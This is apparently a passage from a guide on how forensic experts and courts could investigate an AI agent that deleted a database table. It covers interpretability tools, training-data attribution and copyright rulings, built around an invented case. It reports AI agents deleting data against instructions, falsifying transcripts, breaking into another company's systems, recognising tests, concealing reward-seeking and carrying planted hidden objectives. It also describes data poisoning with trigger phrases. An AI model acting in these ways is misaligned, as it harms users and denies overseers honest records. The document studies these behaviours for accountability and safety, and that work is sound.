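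A missing reply from a tool can distort the results more. Suppose the live database warned the agent that customers were using the table, but the log, and therefore the replays, left out the warning. The experts later find it in the database's own records and repeat the test with it included. The shipped model then deletes in 60 of 1,000 runs and the alternative in 40 of 1,000. The relative risk falls from 4.0 to 1.5, and the lower bound on the probability of necessity falls from 0.75 to 0.33. A developer's expert should look for gaps like this before arguing about statistics.

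Models may also behave well because they recognise a test. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replays because it often recognised the simulation. They also could not tell whether newer Claude models had improved or had become better at spotting tests. A comparison model that recognises tests could look safer in replays than it would be with a customer's real database.

Finally, the alternative may be safer because it does less. A model that refuses every database command will never delete a table, but it also can't clean up customer records. The experts should give both models a large set of ordinary jobs, including some that require deletion, and report how many each completes. If the shipped model finishes 900 of 1,000 jobs and the alternative finishes 880, the developer has little basis for arguing that the alternative is less useful. If the alternative finishes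 only 500, a jury weighing risk against benefit could reasonably prefer the shipped design.

Anthropic faced a choice of this kind with Mythos 5. It trained one version with exercises meant to teach the model to respect boundaries, and another without them. The second did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake, and no longer believes they were particularly responsible for the laziness it had feared.

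A rejected version gives a plaintiff unusually strong evidence that an alternative was feasible, because the developer had already built it. But the released version also had a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions, so if the two versions behave differently in replays, either change could be the cause. To separate them, the developer would have to train a third version with only one of the changes and replay the incident with it too.

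## Looking for the mechanism inside the model

The replays in the invented deletion case suggested that the model gives too little weight to older instructions, but they didn't show how this happens. To find out, the firm's experts have to read the model's activations as it processes the logged text, then change those activations and see whether the model still issues the deletion command.

Investigators need a model's weights to look for the mechanism inside it, and they do not always get them. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said its own researchers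 could not query it either. METR's 91-page report does not contain the words "activation" or "interpretability". METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, so evidence other than the agents' own text would have been useful.

### Linear probes

A linear probe tests whether activations contain specific information, and it takes little enough compute to try first. In the deletion case, the prohibition might no longer have been in the activations when the model wrote the command, or it might have been there but had no effect.

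The experts write several hundred short agent sessions, half of which forbid deletion and half of which allow it. They run each session through the model and save the activations at one layer, just before the agent's next command. A standard fitting procedure then finds the formula that best separates the two groups:

*P*(forbidden) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where *s* = *v*₁*h*₁ + *v*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*.

Each *h* is one activation, each *v* is that activation's fitted weight, and *b* is a constant. For example, if there are only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and *b* is −1, then *s* is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the probability is about 0.82. A real probe uses thousands of activations. The experts check it on sessions that were not used to fit it before applying it to the logged session.

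If an accurate probe gives a high probability for the logged session, the model probably still contained information about the prohibition when it wrote the command. That would count against the model having lost the instruction altogether. It would not show that the model used the information, because a probe detects only a correlation.

A probe can also learn the wrong distinction. If every session that allows deletion involves a test database, the probe may only separate test databases from live ones and still score almost perfectly. The experts can prevent this by writing sessions for both test and live databases, with deletion allowed in some and forbidden in others for each type.

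### Activation patching and ablation

To show that activations affect the command, the experts have to change them. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run into another. They need two texts that differ as little as possible, such as two versions of the logged text from the earlier replays. One repeats "delete nothing" just before the model's turn, and the other has a neutral sentence in the same place. The two texts line up if both sentences have the same number of fragments.

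1. Run the text with the repeated prohibition and save its activations.
2. Run the text with the neutral sentence and measure how strongly the model favours deleting the table.
3. Run the neutral text again, but at one layer and one place in the text, replace the activations with those saved in the first step.
4. Measure again, and repeat for other layers and places.

A common measure, *M*, is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two outputs, here deleting the table and reporting the duplicates. The effect of a patch is

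*E* = (*M*(patched) − *M*(neutral)) / (*M*(prohibition) − *M*(neutral)).

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means it reproduced the whole difference between the two texts. Suppose *M* is −1.0 for the neutral text, −3.0 for the text with the prohibition and −2.6 after the patch. The effect is −1.6 / −2.0, or 0.8, so the copied activations are enough to produce most of the difference that the repeated prohibition makes.

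A 60-layer model processing a session of 30,000 fragments has 1.8 million places to patch. Researchers usually estimate the effects of all these patches at once from gradients, which measure how much the output would change after a tiny change in each activation. They then run real patches at the most promising places, because the estimates may be wrong for larger changes.

Ablation removes a component by setting its output to zero or to its average over ordinary text. The effect is *M*(original) − *M*(ablated). This can show that the decision depends on the component, whereas patching can show that some activations are enough to change the decision.

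An ablation, which disables part of a model, proves little if the behavior persists, because other parts may also produce it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that researchers usually have to change many of a model's neurons, its smallest units, to make it get a single fact wrong. An ablation that does change the behavior can also mislead if it puts the model into a state that no ordinary text would produce.

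### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

Patching may show that the decision depends on layer 35 just before the command, but not what the activations there represent. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of features:

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *h* is the full list of activations at one place, and *b* is a constant list. Each *d* is a fixed pattern, and each *f* is the strength of that pattern on this occasion, which can't be negative. The dictionary may contain more than 100,000 patterns. Training minimises

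(size of the error)² + *λ* × (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …),

where the error is the difference between the real activations and the sum. The second term makes it costly to use many features at once, so most strengths are zero for any given text. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts in which it is strongest. To remove feature 1 from a run, they subtract *f*₁*d*₁ from the activations, and to strengthen it they add more of *d*₁.

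Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used features to explain why a model withholds correct answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 of their two-choice questions correctly. When they added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent, about chance. They traced the fall to an interaction between features that detect harm and features connected with refusal, which reduced how much information the model drew from the correct option. Weakening one refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93 percent, recovering 87 percent of the loss. The researchers present the work as preliminary, but it has the parts a court would want: a measured failure, a proposed mechanism, tests of rival explanations and an intervention that mostly reverses the failure.

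An attribution graph connects features into a chain. Researchers use gradients to estimate how much each active feature contributed to the output, then how much earlier features contributed to those features, and keep the strongest connections.

One such graph is close to the deletion case because it concerns an agent that disregarded its input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The graph indicated that the model had worked out an answer before it called the tool. Features for "ends in 91", from the model's own calculation, then outweighed a feature for "ends in 92", from the tool's reply.

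A graph like this explains one output to one prompt, and leaves out whatever the dictionary did not capture. The feature labels are also interpretations. A feature labelled "permission" might respond to polite wording instead, so an expert who relies on the label should test it on texts that involve permission but not polite wording, and vice versa.

### Putting activations into words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed a method that produces ordinary sentences. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average of

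‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²,

where *h* is the original activation, *z* is the description and *R*(*z*) is the rebuilt activation. If a second model can rebuild an activation from a description, the description must contain much of the same information.

The formula does not require a description to be readable or true. The researchers kept the text readable by first training both copies on summaries of ordinary documents. They measured success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always predicting the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. The finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions still leave out a good deal.

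Descriptions also contain made-up claims. One attributed the words "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain them. The researchers found that broad themes were more often right than specific details, and that claims recurring at neighbouring points in the text were more often true. But they could check only claims about the text itself, because there is no original to compare with a claim about what the model had concluded.

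Editing a description is one way to test such a claim. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyme about a carrot, and the description mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the second line. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description and changed related words too. The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference between them to the model's own activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. This result might mean only that adding "mouse" to the activations makes the model more likely to write the word "mouse".

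Another experiment avoids that problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but under the system prompt, even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and applied the resulting difference to the model, odd answers became much more common. The edit contained no odd numbers, so it probably changed how the model represented the situation.

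In the calculator example, descriptions referred to deception only at the point where the model wrote 491. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. In court, that could distinguish an error from something that sounds like misconduct, so the firm should report where in the session a description appears as well as what it contains.

The method could also show whether replays look like tests to the model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a test in 16 percent of runs of an evaluation for destructive coding, such as deleting important files, although the model never wrote that it suspected one. The rate was below 1 percent in ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. In a sample of 50 real coding sessions, the method flagged two, both about designing evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and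 colleagues caution that such percentages are useful for comparing situations but do not measure how strongly a model suspects a test.

A related tool, the activation oracle, answers an investigator's questions about an activation. It is more convenient, but leading questions can more easily bias its answers. In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, simple rewording changed scores by as much as 10 percent, and the oracles sometimes gave confident answers that were made up. An expert who asks, "Did the model regard the deletion as authorised?" suggests a plausible answer in the question. It is better to collect unprompted descriptions first and keep all of them, including those that don't fit the theory.

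### A broad failure that runs through one feature

Research on emergent misalignment provides the strongest evidence that a vague, general failure can have an identifiable internal cause. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on about 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The effect did not appear when the training examples said the user wanted insecure code for a security class.

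In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI then looked for the mechanism. Dupre la Tour and Mossing summarise the procedure in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025). Wang's team compared the model before and after the harmful fine-tuning and selected the features whose activity had changed most. They then strengthened or weakened each feature, sampled many answers and graded them. The most influential was a "toxic persona" feature, which is active in text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned model made such answers less common.

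This is good evidence of general causation. Nobody wrote the hostile behaviour into GPT-4o or trained it on hostile answers, yet researchers identified a feature they could use to strengthen or weaken the behaviour. This also counters the argument that an emergent failure is too diffuse to locate.

*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* reports a partial replication of this result in two much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice strengthened features for villainous characters and gaslighting, among others. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual neurons before and after fine-tuning in models with emergent misalignment and other planted behaviours. They found that neurons could help an auditor discover what had changed.

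In the research, the investigators knew which fine-tuning had caused the problem and had a copy of the model from just before it. The firm may not have these advantages. In the deletion case, the fault might have developed gradually, and the firm would need the developer's training checkpoints to make a similar comparison.

Comparing averages across many prompts may also miss a feature that mattered in only one answer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing propose latent attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular output. That estimate is closer to what the firm has to prove about its own database.

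### Tests in which the fault is known

An investigator who finds in a deployed model a mechanism that looks convincing has no known answer to check it against. Researchers therefore test their methods on models with a deliberately planted defect, so that the right answer is known.

The best-known model with a deliberately planted hidden objective is one Anthropic built from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a study of 52 biases in reward models. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

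Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave four teams a model with a hidden objective without telling them what it was. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Four teams are too few to measure how much the extra access helps, but the result supports a claimant's argument that ordinary customer access is not enough to find a defect.

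Later versions of the test replaced the human teams with AI agents, so researchers could repeat it many times. In an earlier experiment by Bricken and colleagues, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discuss, agents succeeded when the sparse autoencoder's training data included the invented documents and failed when it didn't. A firm that trains a sparse autoencoder on general text could therefore miss the feature behind its deletion and wrongly conclude that there wasn't one.

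In May 2026 Anthropic reported that agents with a natural language autoencoder found the hidden objective in 12 to 15 percent of runs without seeing any training data. Agents without the autoencoder succeeded in fewer than 3 percent of runs, even when they had other interpretability tools. A typical successful agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias.

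The improvement is real, though the details matter for anyone who wants to cite it:

- The researchers changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals. They calibrated the grader on 22 reports that two of them had marked by hand, then fixed the rules for all runs.
- The result depended on the layer. Autoencoders trained on a layer just before the middle of the model produced descriptions that mentioned reward models, while those trained two-thirds of the way through did not.
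- The tool helped agents find the objective behind the odd behaviours, but did not significantly increase how many of those behaviours they found.

An 85 percent failure rate would be alarming in a forensic test, but an investigator can run this method more than once. If runs were independent and each had a 13 percent chance of success, ten runs would have about a 75 percent chance of producing at least one correct report. The investigator would still have to work out which reports were correct, so a finding from this method is best treated as a lead until someone confirms it by patching or ablation.

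The agents with only the data from the first stage of training did better than those with data from every stage. Those with all the data tended to assume that the fault came from the later stages and searched mainly there, but the incriminating documents were in the first stage.

Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones. Training a model on one narrow subject can leave traces in its activations that are unusually easy to read, though mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removes them. Even so, tests on planted faults are the closest the field has to a known error rate. Anthropic has released an open-source replication of the hidden-objective model, so a developer's experts could run the firm's method on it and measure how often it succeeds.

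### Are single neurons readable after all?

A neuron has one activation, a single number, at each point in the text. The model multiplies this number by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to a running total that the layers share. Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. Many neurons respond to apparently unrelated things, and the leading explanation was that models represent more concepts than they have neurons by using the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

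In October 2026, Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this explanation was mostly wrong. His preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, treat each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimates that about 90 percent of these halves have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He notes that the figures depend on how weak activations are counted and how a single job is defined.

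Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. The researchers removed the weakest 92.2 percent of activations among the neurons they studied in another Qwen model, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy, though random text makes this an easy test. The researchers also acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

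Shone and Dunlap examined what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron makes the model more likely to output "John" both when the text refers to the fourth Gospel's author and when it refers to the password-cracking program John the Ripper. The neuron has the same effect in both cases, though it looks incoherent when judged by the texts that activate it. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases.

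Analyzing the model's neurons rather than features from a sparse autoencoder could help the firm in court, because neurons are part of the developer's product and both sides would examine the same ones. The features belong to a second network that the firm's own expert trained, and another expert's training run might yield a different set.

However, readable neurons would not make an explanation short. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied Goodfire's 2.9 percent limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each text fragment but a larger number, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. A complete account of one deletion command could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons for each fragment. An expert will therefore have to present part of the mechanism and show by intervention that it is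 the part that matters.

### How far developers rely on these methods

The large laboratories have mostly given up, for now, on explaining completely how their models work. Google DeepMind's team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems. Henry quotes the team as writing that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", including those of agents in complex environments.

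Anthropic's team made a similar change and now favours work likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026. One reason is that incidents increasingly need forensic investigation, which often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Another is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so transcripts reveal less. Anthropic already runs monitors on its products based on tools that turn activations into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

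A developer's lawyers would certainly quote that statement against a claimant who relied on the same tools. But the statement concerns monitoring, which is a different task from investigation. A monitor has to judge huge numbers of sessions quickly, and each miss or false alarm matters, whereas an investigator has months to examine one session and can test every lead by experiment. The developer would have a stronger argument if the firm offered descriptions of activations without testing them in this way. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

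Less demanding tools are also improving. The Jacobian lens applies a fixed calculation at each layer to list the concepts a model represents there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report early results from a new version that discards noisy data and more reliably shows the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. In the deletion case, experts could scan the whole session with such a lens and use the more demanding methods only on the minutes before the command.

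### The authorisation feature in the deletion case

Suppose the firm's experts find a feature that is active just before the deletion command. In other texts it is strongest where someone has approved a deletion, so they label it "deletion is authorised". They replay the logged state under four conditions, with these invented results:

| Change to the activations | Deletions in 1,000 replays |
|---|---|
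| None | 180 |
| The feature removed | 60 |
| Random features of similar strength removed | 170 |
| The feature strengthened | 550 |

Removing random features made no clear difference, so the fall to 60 is not just the result of disturbing the model. Compared with that control, removing the authorisation feature lowered the deletion rate by 11 percentage points, give or take about 3. Strengthening the feature raised the rate. In this situation, the model's tendency to delete depends substantially on this feature.

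The experts' calculation for the alternative model, applied here, gives (180 − 60) / 180, or two-thirds. If the usual assumptions hold, removing the feature would have prevented at least two-thirds of the deletions in the unedited replays. But the model still deleted the table 60 times without the feature, so at least one other mechanism can produce the same command, and it may have caused the logged deletion.

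The experts can narrow this down by recomputing the activations for the logged session up to the moment of the command. If the feature is inactive there, this mechanism does not explain the incident; if it is active, the mechanism still might. But every replay started from that same state, and 820 of the 1,000 unedited replays deleted nothing. The feature made the deletion more likely, and the random choice of text determined whether it happened.

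Although the 55 percent figure is the most dramatic in the table, it is the least useful for proving specific causation, because it has the same weakness as Loudon's tests on moving Camrys. If the feature's strength was 4 in the logged session and the experts raised it to 20, the result is weak evidence of what caused the incident. The experts should also test the feature at strengths that occur in ordinary sessions.

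The experts' label for the feature could also be wrong. The feature might represent authorisation, or it might only make deletion commands more likely. The experts could check whether it responds when a user authorises something else, such as sending an email, and whether it stays inactive when a user merely discusses deletion. If it fails these checks, the removal result is still valid, but the experts can no longer tell the jury that the model treated the deletion as authorised.

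An agent that cleans up databases needs some way to represent that a user has approved a deletion, so a feature for authorisation is not a defect in itself. Removing it might stop the agent from making legitimate deletions. The defect, if there is one, is that the feature was active even though the firm had told the agent to delete nothing.

One more experiment would connect the feature to the earlier replays, in which repeating the prohibition cut deletions from 180 to 40. The experts rerun the replays with the repeated prohibition and check whether the feature weakens. If it does, they hold the feature at its original strength while leaving the repeated prohibition in the text. If deletions climb back towards 180, the repetition works mainly by weakening this feature. The firm could then claim that the model is defective because, in long sessions, an early prohibition no longer suppresses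 the feature that leads it to delete. The developer's own experts could test this claim.

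## Tracing the failure to training data and training decisions

The firm's experts in the deletion case now have a candidate mechanism, a feature for authorisation that stays active when it shouldn't. To show where it came from, they need to connect it to something the developer did in training. Suppose they suspect a dataset of 40,000 recorded database clean-ups in which agents routinely deleted records. (The dataset is as invented as the rest of the case.) It is easy to confuse three claims about it:

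- The developer trained the model on the dataset.
- Training on it made the model more likely to delete a table against instructions.
- The developer should not have used it, or should have used it differently.

A file list could prove the first claim without supporting the other two. Even if there were solid proof that the dataset caused deletions, the developer could argue that a careful company would still have used it because it taught the model how to work with databases.

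### Finding the data in the training set

If the firm wins access to the training data, its experts would start by searching for exact matches. Reading trillions of words for every query would take too long, so they would first build an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. Because the list is sorted, each step of a search halves the positions left to check, so finding a phrase among a trillion positions takes about 40 steps. OLMoTrace, a tool the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, uses this kind of index to match answers from the institute's open models against their training data within seconds.

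Fuzzy searches can also find passages with a few changed words, because they measure how much two passages overlap. A common measure is the number of short word sequences the passages share, divided by the number of different sequences in both. "Delete all the duplicate rows now" and "delete all the duplicate rows today" share four of their six different two-word sequences, so their similarity is 0.67. A full paraphrase may share none with the original. Experts can look for paraphrases by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a passage's meaning, but this produces more false matches.

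A search may find nothing because the copy searched differs from the data used in training. The experts therefore also need the data manifest, which should list each file's source, the filters applied to it, the stage of training that used it, and how many times the model was trained on it.

A developer could write a flattering list of its training files after the incident. A cryptographic commitment made at the time of training prevents this. The developer hashes every file, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains, which it sends to a timestamping service. To prove later that a file was on the list, the developer reveals that file and one neighbouring hash at each level, about 20 hashes for a million files, and keeps the other files secret. If the list is sorted by hash, the developer can also prove that an exact file was absent by revealing the two neighbouring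 entries it would have fallen between. This check would miss a copy with one changed character.

The commitment prevents the developer from changing the list later, but it does not prove that the developer trained on that list and nothing else. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose that a verifier rerun short stretches of training between saved checkpoints and test whether each checkpoint is unusually good at predicting the data it was supposedly just trained on. Both checks are possible only if the developer kept its checkpoints.

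### What two courts found in the weights

A model's output can sometimes reveal what it was trained on. In November 2025, courts in Munich and London considered whether a model's weights contain the works used to train it and reached opposite conclusions.

In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, GEMA, which manages music rights, sued over nine German song lyrics and the ChatGPT models 4 and 4o. Both sides agreed that the lyrics were in the training data, according to the judgment of Munich's Regional Court I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025). GEMA's lawyers had asked for the words of each song in simple questions, with web search off, and received clearly recognisable lyrics. The judges thought the texts were too long and complex for this to be chance.

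OpenAI said users can provoke such output, and demonstrated this with a riddle of thirteen small tasks whose answers combined to form lines from two of the songs. The court thought this helped GEMA, because the lawyers had asked plain questions that didn't resemble the riddle. Some of their questions did go through custom agents whose instructions described the agents as experts who knew every lyric. Such instructions might encourage a model to attempt an answer, but they don't give it the lyrics.

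The judges added that when nobody knows the training data, researchers can measure how certain the model is of a text. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability the model gives to each fragment that actually comes next. If every *p* is 0.9, perplexity is about 1.1, and if every *p* is 0.05, it is 20. A very low figure for a long and unusual text suggests that the model has memorised it.

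OpenAI also argued that the model contained no identifiable record of the lyrics, since training only adjusts the weights. The court did not require such a record. It compared the weights to an MP3 file, which discards part of the sound, and to a type of JPEG image whose information is scattered through the file. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court held that storing the lyrics as probability values still counts as reproduction because they can be retrieved.

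OpenAI appealed to Munich's Higher Regional Court, and the appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026. *KI-Urteil* (2026) reported that day that GEMA had largely won a second case in the lower court, against the music generator Suno, but that judgment was not final either.

In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, decided a week before the OpenAI case, the High Court in London considered the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training happened in Britain. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy. But she held that an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy of the work, and that Stable Diffusion's weights never had. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission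 to appeal on this point.

The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Getty argued only that making the model in Britain would have infringed its rights, not that the weights stored its pictures. GEMA had output that matched specific lyrics. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, criticises the Munich court for treating incidental memorisation as copying and stretching the meaning of reproduction. That is a serious objection in copyright law, but GEMA had strong evidence for the factual claim that the lyrics had shaped the weights.

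The firm could cite the Munich judgment to argue that a court need not locate something in the weights to find that training left it there. The judgment would help little beyond that, because it concerned lyrics, which are long and distinctive enough to match to a source. A one-line deletion command appears in too many files to be traced this way.

### Estimating the effect of the data

In the reference test for the second claim, the developer retrains the model without the suspected data, keeps everything else the same, and replays the incident on both versions. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimates that training GPT-4 cost about $40 million, so retraining a model like that ten times would cost about $400 million. Training-data attribution is meant to estimate the result without retraining.

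Its best-known tool is the influence function, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics to machine learning in 2017. Training adjusts the weights *w* to reduce the loss *L*, a measure of how badly the model predicts each of *n* training examples. Let *f* be the quantity of interest, such as the logarithm of the probability of the deletion command in the logged situation. If the weights minimise the average loss, removing one example *z* changes *f* by about

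Δ*f* ≈ (1/*n*) × ∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

∇*L*(*z*) lists how the loss on *z* would change with each weight, and ∇*f* does the same for *f*. The Hessian *H* measures how sharply the average loss curves as the weights move. Where the loss curves sharply, removing an example moves the weights only a little.

Consider a model with one weight, *w*, trained on the numbers 1, 3 and 8. The loss on each example *z* is ½(*w* − *z*)², and *f* is *w* itself. The best weight is the average, 4. *H* is 1, and the gradient for the example 8 is 4 − 8 = −4. The formula predicts that removing 8 will change the weight by −4/3, to about 2.7. The actual best weight without 8 is 2, the average of 1 and 3. The formula gets the direction right but underestimates the size of the change by a third, because one example out of three is a large part of the data. With a thousand examples, it would underestimate the change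 by about a tenth of a percent.

Language models don't meet the formula's assumptions. Training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum, and the loss has many low points, so retraining may end at a different one. For a model with 10 billion parameters, *H* also has 10²⁰ entries. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse and colleagues (2023) applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters by treating layers as independent and approximating each layer's part of *H* with much smaller tables. In their smaller models, the most influential training passages often only shared words with the output. In the largest, they tended to share its theme, so the method may help trace a behaviour that has no fixed wording.

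Other methods leave out *H* and follow the gradients through training. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, estimates how much *z* raised *f* as

−Σ *η* × (∇*f* · ∇*L*(*z*)),

summed over saved checkpoints, where *η* is the size of the training step. This too requires checkpoints. It also produces a great deal of data, because one example's gradient in a 10-billion-weight model takes about 20 gigabytes. Researchers compress each gradient to a few thousand numbers by random projection, which brings a billion examples down from 20 exabytes to roughly 8 terabytes.

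### How well the estimates predict retraining

Researchers test an attribution method by retraining the model without random parts of the training data and comparing the actual changes in output with the changes the method predicted. A rank correlation of 1 between the two means the method ranked every change correctly, and 0 means it did no better than guessing.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) achieved correlations close to 1 between predicted and actual effects for several models, including fine-tuned language models with up to about 2 billion parameters. Earlier methods often correlated only weakly on these models. The method calculates each example's effect exactly through the whole training run, instead of approximating it at the end. This takes several times as much computation as the run itself and must be repeated for each output being investigated. The method also holds the order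 of the data and the other random choices fixed, so it predicts what that particular run would have produced with different training data. A developer could feasibly do this for one incident and one fine-tuning stage.

The evidence is weaker for methods that need less computation, applied to larger models. Li and colleagues (2025) tested influence functions on tasks such as finding harmful examples in fine-tuning data in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings, and that the simpler method of comparing activations often worked better. One reason they give is that a change in the weights does not reliably correspond to a change in behaviour.

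*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang et al., 2025) compared ordinary text search with a gradient-based method, using an 8-billion-parameter model and more than 160 billion tokens (text fragments) of training data. Text search was better at finding passages that stated a fact, while the gradient-based method was better at finding passages that made the model more likely to produce the fact after an extra training step. An expert who offers a matching passage as the cause of a behaviour may therefore have found the wrong text.

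Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that two training runs on identical data give different models, because the starting weights and the order of the data vary. The effect of a dataset is therefore the difference between the range of outcomes with it and the range without it, and comparing a single run from each can mislead.

The firm's experts can use an attribution score for a large model to choose which of ten thousand datasets to test, but they should not present the score as the result of the test.

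### Causes that a text search would miss

Training data may cause a defect even if it contains no suspicious content. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only sequences that contained nothing but numbers in the required format, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent before fine-tuning.

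Harmful traits spread in the same way. When a model trained on insecure code wrote the numbers, the copy trained on them gave harmful answers to some ordinary questions, even though the researchers had removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The effect generally disappeared when the two models started from different weights, which suggests that the numbers carry a statistical trace of one model's weights that affects only similar models.

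Developers often train new models on text from older ones. If an earlier agent with a tendency to delete tables had written spreadsheets for the new model's training, the new model could pick up the tendency even if a reviewer read every line and found nothing wrong. The manifest should therefore name the model that produced each synthetic file, its version and its starting weights. Retraining without the spreadsheets would still reveal their effect, because the test does not require anyone to recognise what is wrong with them.

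Data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful documents in the training set, is hard to trace because a few documents can be enough. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 planted documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. For the largest model, those documents made up about 0.00016 percent of the training data. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, and a subtler one might take more documents. Still, a developer can't rule out a dataset as a cause just because it is a tiny fraction of the training data. An expert can find the documents in seconds by searching for the trigger, but has little to search for if the trigger is unknown.

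### Replies in the wrong language

Two developers have described tracing unwanted behaviour to a cause in training. In Anthropic's case, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to describe the model's activations. In one conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". Across five conversations in five languages, the descriptions named the eventual language well before the model wrote in it, and hardly ever named other foreign languages.

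The model appeared to have inferred that the user's native language was not English. The researchers therefore suspected that the cause was fine-tuning data in which someone had translated foreign-language questions into English but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to detect signs of a hidden native language. The researchers searched the data and found such pairs.

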